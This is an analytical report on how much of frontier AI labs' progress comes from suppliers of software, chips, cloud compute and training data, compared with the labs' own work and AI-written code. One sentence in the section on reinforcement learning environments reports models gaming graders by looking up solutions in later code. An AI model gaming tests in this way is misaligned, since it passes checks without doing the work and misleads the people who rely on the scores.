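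Kernels may be easier to replace, because an agent can check whether a new one gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. OpenAI's GPT Infrastructure advertisement describes automated workflows that generate candidate kernels and changes to the inference server, run them on the target chip, and use the results to guide the next attempt. The aim is to move OpenAI's models to new kinds of chips without tuning everything by hand each time.

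Outsiders benefit from AI too. Helion's developers use a language model to search for a kernel's fastest settings, which they say made the search ten times as efficient. If agents make it cheaper for a lab to write its own code but also improve the free alternatives, the lab has less reason to switch to its own.

The cost of writing the code was probably never the main obstacle to replacing outside software. The Linux Foundation gives a "software value" of $128 million for PyTorch, $93 million for vLLM, $53 million for Ray and $21 million for DeepSpeed, a training library. If these figures are roughly the cost of rewriting the software, replacing all four would cost about $295 million, which the largest labs could have afforded before they had coding agents.

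A lab that wrote its own version would also have to keep improving it. PyTorch's developers made 4,415 commits in the second quarter of 2026, or almost 50 a day. DeepSeek said it didn't release its inference server as an open-source project partly because it lacked the staff to maintain one, and its copy of vLLM was by then more than a year behind the original. Agents could take over some of this work. But a replacement would start with far fewer users to find its bugs, and even a widely used library can contain a serious bug, as the Redis case shows.

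Although AI now writes most of the new code at some labs, agents often build on outside packages instead of replacing them. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes how LinkedIn uses agents to write and improve models. The agents write PyTorch code for the company's existing training platform, and the system can run on GitHub Copilot or Claude Code, both outside products. LinkedIn doesn't develop frontier models, but frontier labs also have reason to let their agents use software that already works.

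Agents can also make it easier to change suppliers. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (2026) presents a system that converts models from TensorFlow, Google's older framework, to JAX. If a conversion that used to take months takes days, a lab loses less when one framework becomes unavailable or falls behind. The lab's counterfactual dependence on that framework shrinks, although its count share stays the same because Google developed both frameworks.

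Vendor software is harder to replace in this way because it is tied to the hardware. Anthropic's custom kernels for Trainium are written in NKI, a programming language that Amazon designed, so they need Amazon's compiler. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon plans to open-source the compiler. Anthropic's engineers or agents could then modify it, but Amazon would still control the chip they write for.

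## How much do labs owe to chip and cloud suppliers?

No AI lab manufactures its own chips. Google designs chips and pays other companies to make them, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. This dependence matters because, as Mertens and colleagues found, training compute explains most of the performance of frontier models. But labs pay for that compute, and their budgets have grown much faster than chips have improved. By a rough calculation, bigger budgets account for at least three-quarters of the yearly growth in training compute, and suppliers' engineering for the rest.

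### Bigger budgets and better chips

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation.

Suppose a lab spent $100 million on its largest training run last year and follows both trends. This year it spends $350 million, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation, so the run is 5.2 times as large (3.5 × 1.49). That is close to the fivefold trend. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up, which gives each factor a share of the growth:

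budget: ln(3.5) ÷ ln(5.2) = 1.25 ÷ 1.65 = 76%

suppliers: ln(1.49) ÷ ln(5.2) = 0.40 ÷ 1.65 = 24%

The suppliers' share could be lower. In an older estimate, Epoch AI put GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, at only about half the cost of training, with other hardware and energy making up the rest. If the rest got no cheaper per unit of computation, a dollar would buy only 1.2 times as much computation each year as the year before, and the suppliers' share would be 13%. That figure is probably too low, since newer chips also need less energy for the same work.

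Performance per dollar depends on prices as well as engineering. If Nvidia doubled a chip's speed and doubled its price, Nvidia's engineers would get no credit under this method.

Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into physical parts. The shares below follow from its median growth rates and don't add up exactly because of rounding:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
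| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

More chips and longer runs both cost more, and together they account for almost three-quarters of the growth, so the two methods roughly agree. This is partly luck, because the methods cover different periods and faster chips usually cost more.

Labs can't keep lengthening their training runs forever, because a lab that trains for too long finishes with older methods and chips than a rival that started later. If runs stop getting longer, compute could grow more slowly after 2027, according to Epoch AI, unless labs train on more chips at once.

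Better use of chips has contributed little to the growth in training compute. Utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves, rose about 10% a year in the 22 models with data, which would account for about 7% of that growth. This part of the growth owes the most to labs' own engineers, who write the kernels and scheduling software that keep chips busy.

Gains may be larger in running finished models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power grew 2.6-fold. The extra 1.8-fold could come from labs' software, or from hardware features such as faster memory that a count of arithmetic operations doesn't include.

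A bigger budget isn't a research output either, and some of the money comes from labs' suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest labs plan infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also buy its models. Broadcom, a chip company, could provide another $42 billion in financing. So the 76% is the share that labs paid for, partly with suppliers' money.

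### From design to data centre

A chip passes through several companies before a lab can use it. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to the processor. Other companies assemble the servers, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave install them and rent them out.

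A lab that designs its own chip still needs most of these companies. OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It designed the chip with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures it, according to TechNews' *OpenAI 首款 AI 推理晶片「Jalapeño」亮相，攜手博通設計、台積電生產* (2026). Each chip has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Broadcom also supplies the network switches and that Celestica will build the surrounding hardware. OpenAI also disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (2026).

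It is hard to say whether Jalapeño counts as OpenAI's own output. OpenAI chose a design to suit its models, but it shared the design work with Broadcom and had no part in the manufacturing.

### Who designs, owns and rents the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs had at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

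| Lab | Compute in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main chips | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google TPU | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Nvidia | Meta |
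| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Nvidia | SpaceX |

Google comes closest to supplying itself. If DeepMind and its parent company count as one lab, the design of the TPU is largely the lab's own output. Google still relies on Broadcom, which shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. DeepMind also shares Google's chips with the company's cloud business, which gets about half of Google's machine learning compute and whose customers include Anthropic.

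Meta owns more AI compute than OpenAI rents, but it has used roughly half of it to recommend posts and advertisements. In late 2025 it also began renting compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceXAI became a supplier to its rival Anthropic, which agreed to rent the entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

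OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. It signed cloud contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Among smaller labs, MiniMax used only cloud services for its R&D compute, and Z.ai relied mainly on them, according to Denain and Wu.

Anthropic's dependence is the best documented, because the company had to describe it to investors before listing its shares. Forlini gives these figures from the prospectus:

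- $417 billion for compute under contracts that start in 2026 or 2027
- $125–150 billion for more capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031
- up to $120.5 billion for compute from SpaceX through 2029
- $125.2 billion in rent over five years for Anthropic Direct, a plan to set up data centres for the company's own use

Forlini puts the total commitment at $542–567 billion, the sum of the first two items. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at roughly $800 billion, about the sum of all four. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also lists the power covered by the contracts, up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. For comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

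Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it. They could put their own needs first, or learn about Anthropic's plans from how much compute it orders. Getting chips at short notice is already expensive. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. The company attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute, according to Sacra.

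Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each workload to the Trainium, TPU, Nvidia or AMD chips that suit it best, in order to rely less on any one supplier. This lowers each supplier's counterfactual share, because Anthropic can move some of its work if it loses one. The software does much less to reduce dependence on TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips for all four designers. Anthropic Direct also leaves Anthropic partly dependent on others, since outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings.

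Labs' budgets may also buy less growth in future. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled, so OpenAI grew partly by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI gives an example in which two labs start with 20% of the world's compute between them and keep growing a third faster than the rest. They reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as suppliers expand production. Suppliers already can't meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies' capital spending was heading for nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

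### Experiments, final runs and customers

A lab can't use all its compute for research, because it also has to serve its customers. For OpenAI in 2024, the estimates by Denain and Wu and a spending breakdown from Epoch AI give roughly this split:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
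| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The first row is the part that pays for research. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between R&D and customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud bill that year at $16.3 billion, so R&D's half was about $8 billion. If final training runs again took a tenth of that half, experiments and related work got a little over $7 billion, or 45% of the total bill. Research would then have had a smaller share than in 2024 but about 60% more money.

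Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. It now has more customers to serve, so that share may have changed.

These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or wait for one another, than during a final training run.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that in 2027, once AI did much of the research, a leading lab would use 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for synthetic data. Running the AI researchers themselves would take only 5–10%, so the lab would use far more chips to test ideas than to come up with them.

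Experiments need so much compute partly because small tests can understate a method's value, as they did with the Transformer. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was plentiful, and it seemed to offer little.

Josephson's team also tested several methods on a small model with 165 million parameters. Together, three methods that work at any size made training about 3.5 times as efficient. The team estimates that the Transformer made training 10 to 50 times as efficient, or more, at large scale. The evidence is limited because the team relied on published papers to classify many methods and ran its own tests at only one size.

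Tom Davidson of Forethought has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can get.

If Josephson is right, suppliers also contribute to labs' software progress. A method that a lab discovers is the lab's own output, but finding it may have taken thousands of rented chips. The calculation that suppliers account for 13–24% of the growth in training compute leaves this contribution out. Software research's possible dependence on chips is also one reason forecasters disagree about whether a feedback loop could continue with a fixed stock of them.

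### Does labs' own AI improve the chips?

If a lab's models help design better chips, some of the progress in hardware is the lab's own work. The best-known attempt is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. It places the blocks one at a time and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. Anna Goldie, one of its inventors, writes in her dissertation that it produces "superhuman" layouts in hours, while people take weeks or months.

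Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reported in 2024 that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in its last three generations of TPU, while Goldie's dissertation gives the number as four. Google also used AlphaChip for its Axion processors, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Other chip designers doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods, and two critical papers appeared in 2023. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the critics hadn't trained the system long enough and had tested it on designs unlike modern chips. They also accused one critic, Igor Markov, of reviewing the evidence without disclosing that he had co-written one of the papers he reviewed.

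Markov told Communications of the ACM that Google still hadn't addressed the main concerns. In the same article, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained that outsiders couldn't verify the results and said Google could have published tests on public benchmarks. *Nature* published the original study in 2021, then corrected it several times and announced an investigation. According to the Wikipedia article *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the journal later added a note that the study had used undisclosed data from commercial design software.

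Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is decent evidence that the tool's layouts are good enough for real chips. It is much weaker evidence that they are better than the alternatives, because a company can keep using a tool that is merely convenient. Even if AlphaChip is as good as its inventors believe, the number of TPU generations that used it doesn't measure its share of the gains. To estimate that share, one would need to know how much slower or more expensive the TPUs would have been without it.

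More recently, OpenAI announced that Jalapeño, the chip it developed with Broadcom, had gone from design to production in nine months, "accelerated by OpenAI's models". Shilov's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026) noted that the two companies gave few details at the time. Nine months is fast, but Broadcom's long experience with custom chips must have helped too, and that figure doesn't show how much time the models saved.

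OpenAI built its Jalapeño chip for inference, not training. Tom's Hardware doubts that the low-precision number format behind the chip's highest speeds is good enough for training. But research also involves a lot of inference, because labs run models to write synthetic data and to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. Chips that serve customers also free other chips for experiments.

### The wait for better chips

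Researchers can use a better training method as soon as they finish testing it, but a better chip takes much longer to reach them. The nine months spent designing Jalapeño ended at tape-out, when the designers hand the finished design to the factory. In late August 2026, OpenAI was running the chips in its labs, and its engineers still planned to raise the clock speed from 1.70 to 1.80 gigahertz.

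Cloud companies then have to install the chips. Epoch AI assumes that chips start operating between one and a half and six months after they are sold. CoreWeave needed about three months in May 2025 and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. If existing buildings have no room, the chips need a new data centre. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, though construction can start while engineers are still designing the chip.

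Design and installation together take 10 to 15 months, not counting manufacturing and testing. Ho's best guess is that better methods make the same amount of compute ten times as effective in a year. An AI model that helps design a chip will probably be several versions out of date by the time labs train a later model on that chip.

The effect of new chips depends on how fast a lab's compute is growing, because labs keep their older chips for several years. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, so 78% of its compute was less than a year old. At that pace, a new generation of chips soon provides most of the lab's compute. If a lab's compute grew by only half in a year and it retired no chips, new chips would make up a third of the total.

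## Who makes the training data?

A lab's training data comes from the public web, companies that sell data, other labs' models and the lab's own models. Only data from its own models counts as the lab's own output. In some kinds of training, these models now write nearly all the text a model learns from, but much of that text would be useless without tasks and marking schemes that outside experts wrote.

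### Public text

People outside the labs wrote most of the text that labs use for pretraining. A developer usually starts from a scrape such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, then extracts the text, removes duplicates and discards pages that seem unhelpful.

The selection of training data has become much more elaborate. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, which left about 9 billion tokens. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its makers trained a small program to predict which pages would improve a language model, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*.

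A lab that builds a filter like this adds its own work to data that came from outside the lab. But filtering creates no new text, and most of the public collections are subsets of the same archive, so the gains from better filtering must eventually run out.

### What experts write

Labs buy text that the web lacks, such as a lawyer's answer to an unusual question with an explanation of what makes it good. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes one such project at Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. A task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. The managers never told the workers which lab they were working for.

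The grading criteria, called a rubric, are often more useful than the ideal answer because a second model can use them to grade thousands of attempts at the same question. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it has no similar test for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

This work can pay well. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. One worker came to Mercor through a copywriting job that started at $45.

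### Tasks for models to practise on

Labs also buy reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises. An environment determines what the model can do, such as run code or click buttons, and what happens when it does. Each task has a prompt and a grader that scores the attempt. In a copy of Excel, for example, the task might be to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a correct one.

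Barber and Denain, in a newsletter for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, smaller AI companies and frontier labs. Most of those who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A high-quality copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost about $300,000, but copies of simple websites cost far less. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent. At that price, even 500 copies would have cost only $10 million.

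A good task has to be the right difficulty for the particular model. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces whatever the better ones did. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. A lab therefore has to keep buying or making harder tasks as its models improve.

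The grader also has to be hard to fool, because models sometimes score well without doing the work, for instance by looking up the solution in a later version of the code. Even widely used tasks can have serious faults. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and 59.4% of the 138 problems checked had substantial faults.

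The computing cost of a task can exceed its price. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts, each with 500,000 tokens at $15 per million:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If the lab uses the task in five training runs, including research runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks and uses the figure to argue that labs should pay for better ones. A lab's own cost may also be well below $15 per million tokens. At $5, the total would be $800, which is still as much as many tasks cost.

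A lab that spends more on tasks also needs to spend more on compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and by Mechanize's estimate Anthropic would need another $1.2 billion of compute to use them.

### How much labs pay suppliers

The largest suppliers are private companies, so their revenues come mostly from press reports:

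| Supplier | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 |
| Mercor | about $360 million | 2025 |
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 |

The Surge figure, from *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026), is the least certain. It is at least plausible, since SiliconANGLE (2025), also the source for the Scale AI figure, put Surge's annual revenue above $1 billion in mid-2025.

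Mercor's figures are more reliable because they come from financial documents that reporters have seen. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. 茄子 (2026) adds in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that about two-thirds of the money goes to the contractors.

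By June, Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). If 91% of that still came from AI developers, they were paying Mercor about $1.8 billion a year. OpenAI alone expected to spend around $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026, more than ten times as much.

Mercor's chief executive, Foody, announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and that its network included more than five million experts (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). But only about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to a Mercor figure reported by 凤凰网.

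China has a similar market. 虎嗅网 reports that Alibaba was said to be leading an investment in UniPat, a data company less than a year old, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. A record of how someone used an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan. Chinese labs have also become more careful buyers. They blacklist suppliers whose data is messy, and they train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps. The results of these tests would directly show how much each supplier contributes, but labs have little reason to publish them.

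Labs also make some of this data themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A lab that does the work itself avoids paying the supplier's margin and keeps its priorities secret.

Secrecy is a concern because rival labs often share suppliers. After Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI and Google reportedly switched to other suppliers for fear of exposing their research plans. In March 2026, hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Lazarus, the files included records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its reinforcement learning systems.

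Suppliers can also spread progress between labs without any leak. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as one the supplier can sell to others, so a lab saves a lot by letting rivals buy the same one. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor now also hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers.

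### Data from the lab's own models

A lab can produce synthetic data by asking a model to rewrite web pages, invent exercises or solve problems. Training on the model's mistakes would do harm, so the lab usually keeps only answers that pass a check. For a maths problem, the check might be whether the final number is right. Reinforcement learning produces such data as a by-product, because a lab can save the successful attempts and use them as examples for its next model.

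The leading closed labs don't publish how much of their training data is synthetic, but the technical reports for some open models do:

| Model | Synthetic part | Model that wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024) | 40% of pretraining tokens, plus 15% rewritten web text | Mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, its "teacher" |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Over 98% of the data for post-training | Mistral's Mixtral at first, then Nvidia's own models |
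| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 600,000 of 800,000 fine-tuning examples | An earlier version of R1 |

The percentages aren't comparable because Phi-4's is for pretraining and the others are for later stages. Phi-4's also depends on whether one counts repeated text. Microsoft had about 290 billion unique tokens of synthetic text and repeated them almost 14 times during training. Without the repeats, synthetic text was about 9% of the dataset.

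Synthetic training data can come from a lab's own models or from another company's. Most of the synthetic text used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 was an outside input, because another company's model generated it. DeepSeek's 600,000 examples were its own output. Nvidia started with an outside model, Mixtral, to train a first version of its own model, which then generated better data for the next version.

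Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-labeled examples in post-training. It used half of them for judging and ranking answers, including training the model that scored the synthetic data, so their influence was probably much greater than you would expect from their number.

### How much progress comes from better data?

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the experiment that found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes, is the clearest evidence on data. It tested seven recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's and ending with that of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2. It also tested seven datasets, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

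The researchers trained all 49 combinations of dataset and recipe with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and trained some of them at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the training texts differed and each model's error on its own text would have been a poor measure. They measured each gain by finding the least compute a newer dataset or recipe needed to match the older one's score. Data improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year, and recipes improved it 1.24-fold.

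Oddly, The Pile, a collection with 22 kinds of sources, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, which help little with easy multiple-choice questions in English. The datasets could have ranked quite differently on a programming test. The experimenters also trained each of the 49 combinations only once, so chance may have affected individual scores.

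The advantage of data may shrink in larger models. Useless text takes up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can learn from a huge, messy collection without much harm. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because the lab runs out of text and has to repeat what remains many times. The experiment also left out expert answers, environments and synthetic data, which labs now spend heavily on.

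Beren Millidge proposed almost the same experiment in 2025 and expected data to matter more. His main example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed most of the difference to data that targets the skills developers test, much of it synthetic. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, and Millidge suspected that it would still answer questions about obscure forum posts better than Qwen3.

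Some of the gain from better data may come from familiarity with a type of test. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) compared older and newer models after giving them all the same extra practice at the kind of question in the test, and the newer models then had only a modest advantage. Such familiarity can still be useful to a lab that wants a model to do a specific job, but it will exaggerate progress on anything else.

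Readers on the forum LessWrong raised another objection in *we run out of data in 2028-2031*. They pointed to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an earlier version of which attributed a 6,930-fold gain to specific changes in methods. An older estimate of the total gain was 22,000-fold, which leaves at most a factor of about 3.2 over 11 years for data and everything else.

But the study of methods measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, which is a poor way to detect the benefit of better training data, while the other experiment measured test scores. A researcher who worked on the study of methods joined the discussion and warned against assuming that data explained the remaining gap. The researcher argued that many specific improvements lead to many specific abilities, and that these can't be added up in a single unit.

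Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks data and methods that help more at larger scale both matter to software progress. Models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by those methods. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress. Data probably accounts for a large part of software progress, but the evidence doesn't support a precise share such as two-thirds.

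### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. In its original form, distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word. A rival lab usually sees only the words the teacher produces, so it sends the teacher many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn how to reach the result.

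In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling other companies' models on an industrial scale. According to the advisory, the six companies extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, used proxies to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions between teams to save money. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself, but they describe these campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

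In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

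The amount of data alone can't show how much rivals' models contribute to a lab's progress, because a small amount of well-chosen text can matter far more than its size suggests. The comparison also depends on the stage of training. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of answers from rivals' models would be less than 0.1% of that. But the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly took from Claude are 16 times as many as the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

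In the supplement to its 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of V3's pretraining, but acknowledged that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, V3 learned from a rival's models even without deliberate copying. Any lab that trains on recent web pages probably also trains on its rivals' outputs to some extent.

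The public evidence suggests that distillation is one factor among several in the progress of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, rather than the main reason for it. All three have published a good deal of original research, and rivals' answers can't supply the software or network design needed to train a large model. Distillation could still have saved these companies months of work. To measure its share, someone would have to train the same model with and without the rivals' answers, and no lab has published such a comparison.

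A student model can surpass the teacher it was distilled from. Microsoft reported that Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on difficult science and maths questions. Once a student can solve some hard problems, its developer can train it further with reinforcement learning, using mostly data from the student's own attempts.

### Who gets the credit?

Reinforcement learning shows how far apart the possible answers can be. Suppose a lab buys one task for $1,000 and its model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, as in Mechanize's example. The model writes 32 million tokens. If the prompt and grader come to 5,000 tokens, the supplier's share depends on the measure:

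| Measure | Supplier's share |
|---|---|
| Tokens in one training run | Less than 0.02% |
| Spending, with $2,400 of compute | 29% |
| Progress lost without the task | Up to 100% |

The last figure would be lower if the lab could write a similar task itself. But the lab's model is just as necessary. A much weaker model would fail all 64 attempts and learn nothing, so the counterfactual share of the lab's model could also be 100%.

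The attempts count as the lab's own output because its model wrote them, even though that model learned from public text and perhaps from outside experts' rubrics.

It makes sense to ask where the new information in training came from, as well as who made the data last. When a model solves maths problems and a computer checks the answers, most of the new information comes from the lab's model and the computer. In law or medicine, the model's attempts are only as useful as the rubric that grades them, so the expert who wrote the rubric deserves more of the credit. The case for calling synthetic data a lab's own work is therefore strongest in maths and programming.

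Whether data counts as bought or home-made can also depend on the contract with the person who writes it. If a lab hires a lawyer directly instead of through Mercor, the lawyer's rubrics count as the lab's own output, even if the rubrics are the same.

Some of the data that labs buy as human work may also come from AI. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors aren't "just using LLMs". If a contractor asks Claude for an answer and Anthropic buys it through a supplier, Anthropic's accounts will list its own model's output as an outside input.

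## What do labs disclose about AI's part in their own research?

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a lab's work AI does, since even text bought as human work may come from a chatbot. The labs can see more, and several published figures in 2026. Nearly all the figures on this question come from the labs themselves. Most are counts of code, some describe how well a model carries out particular research steps, and a few quantify what AI has saved in training.

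### How much of the code does AI write?

| Company | AI's share | Share of what | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code | May 2026 |
| Google | 75% | The company's new code | April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 91.3% | Code changes | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | 80–90% | Not specified | 2026 |

Anthropic gives the most detailed explanation of its figure, which is that Claude writes 80% of its code. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

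Researchers testing an idea write a lot of code that never reaches production, and some production code only serves customers. The share for the code Anthropic's researchers use could therefore be higher or lower than 80%.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's summary instead gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the ratio smaller because output had already begun to rise in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines without measuring their quality.

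Together, the two figures imply that for every 100 lines an engineer merged in 2024, an engineer now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 640. The other 160 would be more than engineers merged in 2024, when they wrote nearly everything by hand. That is a little odd, because one employee told Anthropic that they had last written any code about five months earlier. The most likely explanation is that many of the 160 lines also came from Claude, or from other software. Claude's share would have to be 87.5% for the rest to fall even to the 2024 level.

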